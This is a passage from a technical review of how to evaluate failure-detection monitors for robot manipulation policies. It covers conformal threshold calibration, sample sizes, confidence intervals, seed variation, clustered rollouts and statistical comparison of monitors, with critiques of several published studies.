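### Should a successful rollout ever justify an alarm?

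Farid and colleagues judge a condition by its average outcome, whereas Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *EqC*, label each rollout by its own outcome. Under their labels, a monitor should raise an alarm in failed rollouts and not in successful ones, whether or not the scene was familiar. Like Gu and colleagues, they argue that a policy can succeed in an unfamiliar scene, and they add that calling a person would then be unnecessary and disruptive.

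This rule is right for a monitor that is supposed to predict failure, because it gives no credit for recognising that something has changed. Besides labels, a good test needs rollouts from all four groups.

Zhang and colleagues' simulated test included successful rollouts under altered conditions. Their policy refines each action plan with a learned energy function, and the monitor raises an alarm if this refinement repeatedly departs from the pattern learned from demonstrations. They tested the monitor on ordinary LIBERO rollouts and seven kinds of altered rollouts from LIBERO-Plus, and reported an overall false-positive rate of 8.5%. About five-sixths of the rollouts were altered, and the policy succeeds in about two-thirds of altered rollouts, so these probably supplied nearly 80% of the successes. Even if all the false alarms came from altered rollouts, the false-positive rate for them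 would be only about 11%. This suggests that the monitor tolerates harmless novelty in simulation.

For the physical test, Zhang and colleagues collected 25 successful and 25 failed attempts at a block-stacking task in what they call nominal configurations. Such a test can show whether the monitor detects ordinary failures, but not whether it raises false alarms when the robot succeeds in unfamiliar conditions.

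One good reason to also want an alarm in some successful rollouts is that the success may have been luck. Suppose the policy drops the weighted lid in 40% of attempts. Cleaning up after a drop takes ten minutes, while responding to an alarm takes a person one minute and prevents the drop. Without alarms, cleaning takes an average of four minutes per attempt. An alarm at every attempt would reduce that to one minute, even though 60% of the alarms would count as false under outcome labels.

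Another reason is that staying within validated conditions may be a requirement in itself. A food factory might have approved the robot only for the three lids it tested. If a fourth lid arrives, the robot has to stop, even though it could probably have placed the lid. The evaluator should then label each lid by whether it is on the approved list, score the monitor against those labels, and report the result as novelty detection.

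A laboratory should therefore decide what the alarm is for before the test. If the laboratory reports the alarm rate for each condition as well as for the four groups, readers who need the monitor for a different purpose can still use the results.

### Testing a monitor on a different kind of change

In a cross-shift test, the evaluator trains a monitor on failures under one kind of change and then applies it, without retraining, to failures under another. A monitor that has only learned to recognise the first change will do badly.

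Mahato and Ren (2026) ran such a test entirely in simulation in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*. They used OpenVLA on five LIBERO-10 tasks, with 100 rollouts per condition, and changed only the images the policy received. They covered part of the image with a black rectangle, shifted the image sideways to imitate camera jitter, or rescaled its colours. The policy succeeded in 57 of 100 unaltered rollouts but only 17 of 100 with the rectangle.

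The monitor was a logistic regression on the policy's internal activations. Mahato and Ren trained it to recognise the pre-failure window, a fixed number of steps leading up to a failure. If a lid drops at step 150 and the window is 15 steps long, steps 135 to 150 count as positive. The negative examples were all steps from successful rollouts, plus steps from well before the window in failed rollouts. The researchers left out the steps between those early steps and the window. A script set the failure time, without manual checks, at the first wrong object, drop or lack of progress, or at the time limit if none of these occurred.

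With the rectangle, the monitor's ROC-AUC for individual steps was 97.2%. A baseline that measured how much the policy's actions changed when the image was slightly disturbed got 49.6%. Both figures compare steps within failed rollouts. Since the rectangle was present throughout, the monitor could not have reached 97.2% only by recognising it. But, as with *FailureSpot*, a monitor that only tracked elapsed time could also have scored high.

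Another reason the 97.2% is probably too high is that Mahato and Ren trained and tested the monitor on separate runs with the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the test rollouts may have been close copies of the training ones. They treat the result as a measure of how well the activations separate recorded steps, and make no claim about new rollouts. They also used a 20-step window for training but a 15-step window for testing.

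The same monitor scored 68.9% on failed rollouts with shifted images. That is above chance, so it must have learned something besides the appearance of a black rectangle. It might have learned a sign of failure, but it could also have responded to poor image quality in general or to the stage of the task. The result is too weak to justify relying on the monitor under a new kind of change.

The colour test produced no failures in 100 rollouts, so its ROC-AUC is undefined. This is odd, because the policy failed in 43 of the unaltered rollouts, which started from the same positions. The colour-test logs need checking before anyone concludes that the colour change was harmless.

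Mahato and Ren also measured how often the monitor would interrupt the robot on unaltered images. They set the threshold so that 5% of the steps in a set of unaltered rollouts scored above it. On that same set, the monitor still issued an average of 3.32 separate warnings per rollout. Some may have been correct, since the policy often fails at these tasks even with unaltered images, but an operator would probably find that many warnings unacceptable.

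A laboratory could run a better version on a physical robot. For the lid task, it could train the monitor on failures with the wide knob and test it under a dim lamp, with new starting positions and a lamp setting at which the policy sometimes succeeds. It should then compare each pre-failure window with the same steps of successful rollouts under the same lamp, so that neither lighting nor elapsed time could explain a difference in scores. If the lid slips at step 150, for example, the scores from steps 135 to 150 should be higher than those from the same steps of the dim-lamp successes.

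## Setting alarm thresholds from a few physical rollouts

A threshold that few individual steps exceed can still be exceeded in many rollouts, as the frequent warnings from Mahato and Ren's monitor showed. It is therefore better to set the threshold from the highest score in each rollout. Conformal prediction uses these highest scores and can bound the false-positive rate even with only a few successful rollouts.

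### Conformal prediction step by step

1. Collect M successful rollouts under normal conditions. They must be new to the monitor, so nobody can have used them to train it or to choose its settings.
2. Run the monitor on each rollout and note the peak score.
3. Sort the M peaks from lowest to highest.
4. Choose d, the permitted false-positive rate, and calculate ⌈(M + 1)(1 − d)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
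5. Use the peak at that position in the sorted list as the threshold. If the position is greater than M, there are too few rollouts to support that d.

Suppose ten successful lid rollouts have peaks of 0.31, 0.34, 0.38, 0.40, 0.42, 0.45, 0.47, 0.52, 0.58 and 0.71. For a d of 20%, 11 × 0.8 is 8.8, which rounds up to 9, so the threshold is the ninth peak, 0.58. For a d of 10%, 11 × 0.9 is 9.9, which rounds up to 10, so the threshold is the tenth peak, 0.71.

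This works because an eleventh successful rollout from the same distribution is equally likely to take any rank among the eleven peaks. The chance that its peak exceeds all ten others is therefore 1/11, or 9.1%. The chance that it exceeds the ninth peak is 2/11, or 18.2%, because it then has to be one of the top two. This holds whatever the shape of the monitor's score distribution. The +1 in the formula accounts for the new rollout. Without it, an engineer would use the ninth peak for a d of 10% and get false alarms in about 18% of successful rollouts.

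The bound applies only to false alarms. A monitor that never alarms satisfies it, and raising the threshold from 0.58 to 0.71 could make the monitor miss every failure whose score peaks between those values. To bound missed failures in the same way, the engineer would need failed rollouts. A threshold just below the lowest of 19 failure peaks would miss at most 5% of new failures from the same distribution, on average. But the next failure may be of a new kind, which this bound would not cover. There may also be no threshold that satisfies both bounds, as when the lowest failure peak is 0.50 and the highest success peak is 0.71.

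New successful rollouts must also come from the same distribution as the calibration rollouts. If a different lamp added 0.2 to every score, three of the ten lid rollouts would peak above 0.71, and the false-positive rate would be closer to 30% than 10%.

### How many successes a threshold needs

The highest peak is the strictest threshold the method can give, so the smallest d it can support is 1/(M + 1). With ten successes that is 1/11, or about 9%. A d of 5% needs at least 19 successes.

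Even then, the bound holds only on average over all the calibration sets the laboratory might have collected, and any one set may contain unusually low peaks. If the threshold is the highest of ten peaks, the real false-positive rate exceeds x only when all ten fall within the lowest 1 − x of the distribution, which has a probability of (1 − x)¹⁰. A laboratory that calibrates on ten successful rollouts therefore has about a 5% chance of a real false-positive rate above 26%, and a 39% chance of one above the nominal 9.1%.

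The last column below gives the number of successes needed for 95% confidence that the real rate is within the limit. Both columns assume the threshold is the highest peak.

| Permitted false-positive rate | Successes needed for the bound to hold on average | Successes needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 14 |
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |

If the policy succeeds in 85% of attempts and each attempt takes four minutes, collecting 59 successes takes about 70 attempts and just under five hours. That is a reasonable amount of time for a laboratory that needs a dependable 5% false-alarm rate. Establishing a dependable 1% rate would take about 23 hours, so few laboratories will have one for a physical robot.

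With so few rollouts, a single one can determine the threshold. Without the lid rollout that peaked at 0.71, the other nine would still support a d of 10%, but the threshold would be 0.58. An odd-looking score doesn't justify discarding that rollout, since future successes will sometimes look odd too.

### How Sentinel and FIPER set their thresholds

Published physical calibration sets are often this small. Römer and colleagues calibrated FIPER on 50 successful rollouts for each simulated task but only ten for each physical one. Two of their five tasks, including the chair, use recordings from Sentinel, Agia's monitor that combines STAC with a vision-language model.

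Sentinel appears to set its threshold at the 95th percentile of the calibration scores, which corresponds to a d of 5%. Ten rollouts are too few for that, but many statistical packages will still return a threshold by interpolating between the two highest values, which gives 0.65 for the lid peaks. On average, a new successful rollout exceeds a threshold between those two values 9% to 18% of the time, which is about two to four times the intended false alarm rate.

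Römer and colleagues averaged their results over ten levels, from 90% to 99% (d from 10% down to 1%). Fifty calibration rollouts are enough to support every level except 99%, but ten are enough only for 90%. The physical tasks had ten, so their false-positive rates aren't guaranteed at the other nine levels.

The shortage of calibration rollouts is worse for a threshold that varies over the rollout. Such a threshold is useful because many scores start low and rise later, so a score of 0.5 might be alarming at step 10 but ordinary at step 150. Römer and colleagues build one with a conformal guarantee, called a band, by dividing the calibration rollouts into two parts. They use the first part to compute the average score at each timestep. For each rollout in the second part, they find the largest deviation from that average, and they use these deviations instead of peak scores to set the band's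 width. If ten rollouts are split equally, only five are left to set the width, and the smallest d they can support is 1/6, or 17%. The band's formula also uses an ordinary quantile, without the +1 that the constant threshold's formula includes.

FIPER did best with a third kind of threshold, which treats each timestep separately. The conformal guarantee does not cover this threshold, because a score can cross it at any of many timesteps. If a score had an independent 5% chance of crossing at each of ten steps, it would cross at least once in 40% of successful rollouts. Real scores change gradually, so the effect is usually smaller.

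| FIPER's threshold | Covered by the guarantee | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Time-weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Yes | 59% | 13% | 61% |
| Band | Yes | 72% | 16% | 62% |
| Separate for each timestep | No | 91% | 35% | 65% |

These are averages over the five tasks and ten levels, and the permitted false-positive rate averages 5.5%. FIPER's main results use the third threshold, whose actual false-positive rate was more than six times the permitted average. That threshold gives earlier and more frequent detection but many more false alarms. This may be a good trade, but anyone using it can't also claim the guarantee on the false-positive rate.

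The constant threshold and the band also exceeded 5.5%. This is consistent with the theory, because most of the successes in the test came from altered conditions, which the guarantee doesn't cover. Both physical tests used only altered rollouts, so they could not show whether the bound holds on a real robot under normal conditions.

FIPER raises an alarm only when both of its scores are too high, so its false-positive rate can't exceed that of either score alone, and a bound on either score's rate also applies to FIPER. If a monitor alarms when either score is too high, its false-positive rate is bounded by the sum of the rates permitted for each score. To keep the total within 10%, an engineer could allow each score 5%, which takes 19 successful rollouts. The same 19 rollouts can calibrate both scores.

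### Reusing rollouts for training and tuning

A monitor tends to give lower scores to successful rollouts it was trained on. Römer and colleagues nevertheless used the same successful rollouts to train FIPER's novelty score and to calibrate its threshold. They acknowledge that the guarantee strictly requires separate rollouts but say that reusing the same ones worked well in their experiments.

Suppose the novelty scores of the ten lid rollouts peak no higher than 0.5 after training, while those of new successes often reach 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 would then cause many more false alarms than the formula implies. Unlike a monitor that uses only the novelty score, FIPER is partly protected because an alarm also requires a high entropy score, which does not come from a trained network.

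Choosing a monitor's settings on the test rollouts makes its results look too good. FIPER adds up each score over a sliding window of recent planning steps. Römer and colleagues tried windows of 1 to 50 steps and all three kinds of threshold, then kept the combination with the highest time-weighted accuracy across all their evaluation tasks. They did the same for the competing monitors, so the comparison between monitors is more trustworthy than the individual figures, although FIPER had two windows to adjust and the others had one.

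Suppose ten settings all have a true balanced accuracy of 70%, and a laboratory tests each on 10 failed and 10 successful rollouts. If the settings make independent errors, the highest score will be about 85% on average. Settings with similar window lengths make many of the same errors, so in practice the highest score is inflated by less, but the laboratory can't tell how much less from the test rollouts alone.

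Requiring one setting for all five tasks also limits this inflation, although the setting may suit some tasks badly. The chosen windows for FIPER were 25 and 50 planning steps, but the longest chair rollout had only 22, so on that task the monitor added up every score since the start.

*SAFE* avoided tuning on the tasks it held out for testing, but it used the same set of rollouts to choose the detector's settings and to calibrate the threshold. It chose the settings that best separated successes from failures in that set, so the successful rollouts in it probably scored lower than new ones would. That would make the threshold too low and raise the false-positive rate.

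### A three-way split

To avoid these problems, a laboratory should keep separate rollouts for tuning, calibration and testing. The split below uses the 35 pilot trials and 120 test trials from the earlier plan for the lid task and adds 45 normal trials, which take three hours at four minutes each.

| Set | Rollouts | What the laboratory does with them |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning | 35 pilot trials and 15 normal trials | Trains the monitor and chooses its features, window length, kind of threshold and d |
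| Calibration | 30 normal trials over at least two days | Calculates the threshold once |
| Test | 36 normal and 84 altered trials | Measures the true-positive rate, false-positive rate and detection time |

If the policy fails in 15% of normal trials, the calibration set will contain about 25 successes. For a d of 5%, ⌈26 × 0.95⌉ is 25, so the threshold is the highest peak. The expected false-positive rate is 1/26, or 3.8%, but the actual rate has a 5% chance of being above 11%. The laboratory would need 39 successes to use the second-highest peak instead.

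Calibration should come before the test, on different days, as it does in actual use. If the gripper pads wear down or the daylight changes in between, the test results will include the effect on false alarms. The laboratory should write down the threshold before the first test trial. If someone changes the window length after seeing the test results, the 120 test trials become tuning data, and an unbiased estimate requires new trials.

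The time limit should be the same in all three sets. A success that takes 600 steps has more chances to cross a threshold than the 400-step successes used to set that threshold, and a band is undefined after the last calibrated step.

The pilot trials cover every type of strong change, so the laboratory should leave one type's pilot trials out of the tuning set to keep that type unfamiliar for the test.

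Some laboratories will have time for only 40 or 50 physical trials. They should tune settings such as window length in simulation, or reuse those from an earlier paper, and divide the physical trials between calibration and testing. A slightly unsuitable window length may reduce accuracy, but the test results will still include that loss. If the same rollouts are used for both calibration and testing, the laboratory can't estimate the false-positive rate fairly.

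### What happens when conditions change

A threshold with a d of 10% should give a true-negative rate of at least 90%. *SAFE* compared these nominal rates with measured rates on five benchmarks, calibrating on one set of tasks and testing on others. The true-negative rates were close to nominal on two simulated benchmarks and below nominal on the other three, including the one on the physical Franka arm. None of the competing monitors matched the nominal rates on all five benchmarks either. The paper's explanation is that scores from new tasks may not follow the same distribution as scores from the calibration tasks.

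More rollouts of the same tasks would not solve this. Suppose a laboratory has 20 successes from each of ten tasks and wants a bound for an eleventh. The 200 rollouts are not 200 independent examples of what a new task looks like, because rollouts from the same task resemble each other. If the laboratory picks one success at random from each task, it has ten comparable peaks, and the smallest d they can support is again 1/11. Even that assumes all eleven tasks can be treated as drawn from the same pool. Rollouts that share a day, lamp or operator also resemble each other, so 30 calibration rollouts from one morning provide little information about other mornings.

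The obvious remedy is to recalibrate with rollouts from the new conditions. Rajaprakash and colleagues tested this with SAFECAST, a version of the *SAFE* detector. They added altered rollouts to the calibration set (recalibration), to the monitor's training set (retraining), or to both. The table shows the results on their physical arm, with F1 averaged over permitted false-positive rates from 10% to 90%.

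| | π0 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Normal successes for calibration | 14 | 19 |
| Altered successes added | 9 | 12 |
| F1 with normal rollouts only | 41% | 75% |
| F1 after recalibration | 45% | 75% |
| F1 after retraining | 58% | 81% |
| F1 after both | 54% | 81% |

Retraining improved F1 much more than recalibration alone, which had little effect. At a permitted rate of 10%, which is closer to what an operator would accept, recalibration changed F1 by less than one percentage point for either policy. The average F1 for π0 also stayed below that of a monitor that always alarms.

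The calibration sets were small because only successes count towards the threshold. Rajaprakash and colleagues list 72 calibration rollouts for π0, but 49 of them failed. The 14 normal successes support a d of about 7%, and all 23 successes support about 4%.

Recalibration looks better on their other measure, which rose from 26% to 34% for π0. They call it ROC-AUC, but it is the area under only the part of the curve that their thresholds covered, so a figure below 50% doesn't mean the monitor did worse than chance. Recalibration leaves the monitor's scores unchanged, so some of the increase may come from the new thresholds covering more of the curve. Neither of these two measures can replace the most direct test, which would compare the measured false-positive rate with the permitted one before and after recalibration.

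Covering more kinds of change did not reliably help either. In simulation, Rajaprakash and colleagues trained and calibrated monitors on a wider mixture of changes, including lighting, table textures and other ways of phrasing the instruction. These monitors generally did worse than those trained and calibrated with only extra objects and simple paraphrases.

### Training in simulation, calibrating on the robot

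Setting thresholds takes far fewer rollouts than training a monitor, so a laboratory might train the monitor in simulation and use its physical rollouts only for calibration. Rajaprakash and colleagues tried this with π0. For that policy, they list 539 simulated training rollouts, including 31 failures, and 76 physical ones, including 53 failures. They calibrated the simulation-trained monitor on altered physical rollouts. They list 30 of these, including nine successes.

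On the physical arm, the simulation-trained monitor had an average F1 of 52% and a partial ROC area of 41%, compared with 48% and 23% for a monitor trained and calibrated only on physical rollouts. This is encouraging, because the simulation-trained monitor could easily have been useless on real images. But the best physically trained versions in the paper's main results had F1 scores of 54% and 58%, so whether simulation training beats physical training depends on which physically trained monitor it is compared with. Training in simulation is most attractive when a laboratory can't collect enough physical failures to train on.

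The lowest d that nine successful rollouts can support is 10%, and even then there is a 5% chance that the real false-positive rate is above 28%. Rajaprakash and colleagues caution that SAFECAST in practice improves the match between calibration and use but does not restore the formal guarantee under arbitrary changes. They add that detection may get worse under changes the added rollouts do not cover.

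The guarantee holds for a mixture of conditions as a whole if the calibration successes are a random sample of the successes the robot will have in use. Suppose a fifth of the successes in use involve a red lid and d is 5%. The monitor could raise a false alarm in 25% of the red-lid successes and in none of the others, and still meet the bound. To guarantee 5% for the red lid, the laboratory needs at least 19 red-lid successes and a separate threshold for them, and the robot needs the lid color as an input to choose the threshold.

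A laboratory can rarely do that for every condition. Instead, it can set one threshold from normal rollouts, claim the bound only for normal conditions, and measure the false-positive rate under altered conditions in the test.

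## Drawing conclusions from small numbers of trials

A physical test often contains only ten or twenty failures, so the measured rate can be far from the monitor's true rate. Suppose the robot fails at the lid task ten times and the monitor raises an alarm every time. The measured true-positive rate is 100%, but a monitor that catches only 80% of failures would also catch all ten about 11% of the time.

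An exact binomial interval, also called a Clopper-Pearson interval, gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a count. For ten detections out of ten, the lower limit is the rate p at which the monitor would detect all ten only 2.5% of the time. Solving p¹⁰ = 0.025 gives 69%, so the 95% interval runs from 69% to 100%. If the monitor stays silent in seven of ten successful rollouts, the 95% interval for its true-negative rate runs from 35% to 93%. At a true rate of 35%, it would stay silent in seven or more rollouts 2.5% of the time, and at 93%, it would stay silent in seven or fewer 2.5% of the time.

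The Wilson interval is an approximation and is usually a little narrower than the exact interval. For ten out of ten, it runs from 72% to 100%. The exact interval is safer for a main claim based on a few trials because it covers the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is.

| Number of rollouts | Interval if the rate is 70% | Interval if the rate is 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% to 93% | 69% to 100% |
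| 20 | 46% to 88% | 83% to 100% |
| 40 | 53% to 83% | 91% to 100% |
| 100 | 60% to 79% | 96% to 100% |

Only failed rollouts count towards a true-positive rate, so for detection, a test with 100 rollouts and ten failures belongs in the first row.

A laboratory may only want to claim a minimum, such as "this monitor catches at least 90% of failures". Detecting 29 failures without a miss supports that claim with 95% confidence, by the same arithmetic as for a threshold set at the highest calibration peak. If the monitor misses one failure, the claim requires considerably more trials.

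| Claimed true-positive rate | Failures needed with no misses | Failures needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 |

The laboratory has to choose the number of failures before the test. If it instead keeps testing until it gets 29 detections in a row, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

The planned 120 trials of the lid task would produce about 41 failures and 79 successes. If the monitor caught 33 of those failures and raised false alarms in 8 of the successes, its true-positive rate would be 80%, with an interval from 65% to 91%, and its false-positive rate would be 10%, with an interval from 4% to 19%. These intervals are narrow enough to reject a bad monitor but too wide to measure a good one precisely. Estimating a true-positive rate of 80% to within about 10 percentage points either way requires around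 62 failures, and to within 5 points around 246. At the plan's failure rate, that means 180 or 720 trials, or 12 or 48 hours of robot time at four minutes each.

### How large FIPER's tests were

Römer and colleagues give the size of each test set. The last two columns below are calculated from the success rates they report.

| Task | Setting | Normal rollouts | Altered rollouts | Failures | Successes |
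|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | Simulation | 100 | 300 | About 140 | About 260 |
| Stacking blocks | Simulation | 200 | 600 | About 464 | About 336 |
| Pushing a T-shaped object | Simulation | 150 | 150 | About 197 | About 103 |
| Folding a rope | Physical | 0 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Pushing a chair | Physical | 0 | 20 | About 7 | About 13 |

On the rope task, FIPER had a true-positive rate of 100% and a true-negative rate of 70%. These are averages over ten threshold levels, so the 70% is equivalent to seven successes out of ten but isn't an actual count. Treated as counts, the two rates have the intervals calculated above, 69% to 100% and 35% to 93%. The true-positive rate on the chair task is slightly more uncertain. The reported success rate of 67% isn't possible with exactly 20 rollouts, so the split between failures and successes is unclear. If there were seven failures and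 FIPER caught them all, the interval for its true-positive rate is 59% to 100%.

With samples this small, a small difference between two monitors is weak evidence that one is better. FIPER's entropy score, used alone, had a true-negative rate of 64% on the rope, six points below the full monitor. With ten successful rollouts, each counts for ten points, so the gap is a little over half a rollout.

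Only 40 of the 1,540 rollouts were on a physical robot, which isn't apparent from the averages over all five tasks. Each task has equal weight, so one chair rollout counts 40 times as much as one stacking rollout. Including the two physical tasks raises FIPER's average balanced accuracy from 70% to 78%, but a few different outcomes on the robot would have changed that average noticeably. Averaging over tasks is sensible when every task has a decent sample.

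None of the physical intervals apply to normal conditions, which neither physical test included.

### Seeds are not trials

Römer and colleagues also report a standard deviation beside each result, and most are tiny. On the rope task, the true-negative rate is 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.00. The standard deviations are over five random seeds, which determine such things as the starting weights of the monitor's networks. The appendix lists one test set per task, and the chair rollouts are recordings from an earlier paper, so each seed almost certainly scored the same rollouts. The standard deviation of 0.00 therefore doesn't mean that the rate is known to within a percentage point.

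The uncertainty from having only ten successful rollouts is much larger than the spread across the five repeats. The standard error of a 70% rate measured on ten rollouts is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10), or about 14 percentage points. A spread of zero shows only that all five repeats gave the same answer. FIPER's entropy score has no network to train, so its spread is zero on every task, and it would still be zero if the test had contained only two rollouts.

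The spread over seeds measures how much a monitor changes when someone trains it again. On the chair task, FIPER's novelty score alone had a true-negative rate of 61% with a standard deviation of 30 points. Retraining the same kind of network on the same ten rollouts gave very different false-alarm rates, which matters to an engineer who plans to train one copy and put it on a robot.

Seligmann and colleagues report what they call 95% confidence intervals over three seeds. They state in their appendix that all three seeds use the same rollouts, and that only the sampled action plans and the noise used to extract features differ between seeds. Their score for the consistency of successive plans involves no randomness, so its intervals have zero width.

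Some of the other intervals include impossible values, since precision can't exceed 1. For a competing monitor based on the policy's training loss, the precision on the kitchen task with π0.5 is 0.67, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.32. Three seeds with precisions of 1, 1 and 0 would give these limits if the interval were calculated as the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With only three values, the multiplier should be 4.3, so intervals calculated with 1.96 are less than half as wide as they should be, even if they are meant to describe only the variation between seeds.

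The most misleading case is the Stack T task with X-VLA. The policy succeeded in 21% of 104 rollouts, or about 22. The researchers used 20 successes for calibration, which left about two for measuring false alarms. The reported accuracies fit this count, because STAC, which raised no alarms, was right on only 2% of the remaining rollouts. The researchers report a true-negative rate of 1.00 for the combined monitor, with an interval from 1.00 to 1.00. The exact interval for two out of two is 16% to 100%. With π0.5, calibration left about 12 successes on the same task, and a perfect score on those has an interval from 74% to 100%.

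A laboratory should report the two kinds of uncertainty separately. It can choose one seed before the test, as it would for a deployed monitor, and report the exact interval for that seed, followed by the range over the other seeds. When there are plenty of rollouts, bootstrapping, which draws new samples at random from the existing rollouts, can combine the two. It fails when the monitor makes ten detections out of ten, because every new sample also has a detection rate of 100%.

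### Rollouts that resemble each other

Binomial intervals assume that the rollouts are independent, which is often untrue. For example, in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) ran two shirt-folding policies five times from each of five starting conditions. The policies had similar overall success rates, 72% and 80%, but both succeeded every time from three of the conditions and mostly failed from a fourth. If an evaluator had used the easy conditions for one policy and the hard ones for the other, the comparison would have shown a large difference.

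Statisticians describe this resemblance with the intraclass correlation, here r, which is 0 if two rollouts from the same group are no more alike than any others and 1 if they always have the same outcome. With m rollouts in each group, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × r

Dividing the number of rollouts by this factor gives the effective sample size, the number of independent rollouts that would carry about as much information.

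For the first shirt policy, the published counts imply a correlation r between about 0.57 and 0.75, depending on how its three remaining successes split between the last two conditions. The 25 rollouts therefore provide as much information as six to eight independent ones about how the policy would do from new starting conditions. Five conditions are too few to estimate r well, but the correlation was clearly strong.

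Weaker correlations also matter when the groups are large. Suppose a laboratory runs 60 rollouts on each of three tasks, and r within a task is only 0.1. The factor is 1 + 59 × 0.1 = 6.9, so the 180 rollouts carry about as much information as 26 independent ones. With ten rollouts on each of 18 tasks, as in RoboDojo's physical test, 180 rollouts would carry about as much information as 95 independent ones. More rollouts on the original three tasks would barely help, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 3/0.1, or 30.

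This loss applies only to claims about tasks outside the test. If the laboratory only wants to know how the monitor performs on those three tasks, it can treat the tasks as fixed and use all 180 rollouts. Schneider and colleagues tested their monitor in 178 rollouts on three tasks. That is a reasonable number for describing how the monitor performs on those tasks, but a small one for predicting how it would perform on a fourth.

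Suppose a monitor catches 19 of 20 failures on one task, 17 of 20 on another and 12 of 20 on a third. Pooling the trials gives 48 of 60, or 80%, with an exact interval from 68% to 89%. But if the three tasks are a sample of all the tasks the robot might do, the relevant data are three rates: 95%, 85% and 60%. Their standard error is 10.4 points, and the multiplier for three values is again 4.3, so the interval is 80% plus or minus 45 points. Three tasks are too few to support a claim about tasks in general, so the laboratory should report each rate separately.

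A 400-step rollout produces 400 monitor scores but only one outcome, and neighbouring scores are nearly identical. A confidence interval calculated from thousands of steps is therefore far too narrow unless the calculation groups steps by rollout. When robot time is limited, adding new starting conditions, days or tasks is usually better than repeating those already in the test.

### Comparing two monitors

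If two monitors score the same rollouts, the evaluator should compare them rollout by rollout. Suppose monitors A and B give these verdicts on 40 rollouts:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 26 | 7 |
| A wrong | 2 | 5 |

Monitor A is right on 33 of the 40 rollouts and monitor B on 28. The 31 rollouts on which both are right or both are wrong contain no evidence about which is better, so the exact McNemar test uses only the other nine, of which A is right on seven and B on two. If the monitors were equally good, each of the nine would be as likely to favour one as the other. The chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would then be 2 × (1 + 9 + 36)/512, or 0.18. A lead of five rollouts in 40 is therefore weak evidence that A is better.

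An eight-to-one split would give p = 0.04. Reaching p < 0.05 takes at least six disagreements, and if there are only six, all must favour the same monitor. If the long-run rates matched those in the table, the laboratory would need about 110 rollouts to have an 80% chance of a significant result.

Testing both monitors on the same 40 rollouts still makes the comparison more precise. The standard error of the difference is 7.2 points, but would be 9.4 points if each monitor had its own 40 rollouts. Matching the paired precision would then take 68 rollouts per monitor. Readers can't reconstruct the paired test from two accuracy figures, so papers should publish the table of agreements or the verdict for every rollout. They should also split these results into failed and successful rollouts, because a monitor that rarely alarms can score higher just because most of the test rollouts were successes.

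In live trials, two fast monitors can run on the same rollouts, but a monitor that slows the policy needs separate ones. Comparing monitors on separate rollouts is like comparing two policies, for which Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend matching the starting conditions and interleaving the trials so that the evaluator doesn't know which policy is running.

Their pancake-flipping example shows how much doubt can remain. One policy succeeded in 15 of 18 attempts (83%) and another in 11 of 17 (65%). Starting from the assumption that every success rate was equally likely, they estimated an 11% probability that the second policy was actually better. A percentage is not enough without a count, because the strength of the evidence also depends on the number of attempts. When they kept the percentages about the same but raised the counts to 150 of 180 and 110 of 170, the distribution of likely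 differences no longer included zero. When they lowered the counts to 5 of 6 and 6 of 9, the evidence was weaker than with the original counts.

Small tests can detect large effects. The first shirt policy succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts, but after someone reorganised the laboratory, it failed in all eight new attempts from the same four starting conditions. If the outcomes were independent and nothing had changed, all 13 successes would fall in the first 20 attempts about 0.2% of the time. Clustering makes this evidence somewhat weaker, but the drop is hard to dismiss. A laboratory that tests monitors over several weeks should repeat a few fixed normal conditions in every session, so that it notices such a change before pooling the results.

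The types of failure can be informative even when the success rates aren't. In another experiment, two policies placed an energy bar on a tray in 13 and 14 of 20 attempts, a difference too small to show which is better. But six of the first policy's seven failures were failed grasps or early drops, while in all six of its failures the second policy picked up the bar but didn't get it onto the tray. If the type of failure were unrelated to the policy, a contrast this strong would have a probability of about 0.5%. Similarly, a short list of the failures a monitor missed can be more useful than reporting its miss rate to another decimal place. For example, four misses that all involve a slipping lid suggest a specific weakness.

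### Stopping early

Checking the results every evening and stopping as soon as one monitor is significantly better makes a false positive more likely, because each check adds another chance of one. If two monitors are equally good and the laboratory tests for a difference at five evenly spaced points, using the usual 5% level each time, it will wrongly declare a winner about 14% of the time in large samples. With ten checks, this rises to about 19%.

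*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) takes up the question of when to stop such a comparison between robot policies. For two monitors on the same rollouts, a simple method is to keep a running total that starts at 1:

1. Ignore every rollout on which both monitors are right or both are wrong.
2. Multiply the total by 1.5 if only A is right, and by 0.5 if only B is right.
3. Keep a second total with the multipliers the other way round.
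4. Stop and declare a winner if either total reaches 40.

If the monitors are equally good, the average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1, so neither total tends to grow. By Ville's inequality, the chance that a given total ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40. With two totals, the chance of wrongly declaring a winner is at most 5%, however often the laboratory checks them.

After the seven-to-two split, A's total is 1.5⁷ × 0.5², or about 4.3, so the test would continue. Checking after every rollout requires more evidence, so A needs ten straight wins from the start to reach 40, whereas six would be enough in a single test at the end. If A really wins seven out of nine disagreements in the long run, its total will reach 40 after about 23 disagreements on average, or roughly 100 rollouts, which is close to the fixed test's 110. A larger difference between the monitors would end the comparison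 sooner. The laboratory should also set a maximum number of rollouts and report the comparison as undecided if neither total reaches 40 by then.

### How the failure rate changes the meaning of an alarm

When a monitor raises an alarm, the probability that the robot is really failing depends on how often the robot fails in general. This is true even if the monitor has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10% everywhere.

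| Failure rate | Correct alarms per 1,000 rollouts | False alarms per 1,000 rollouts | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |

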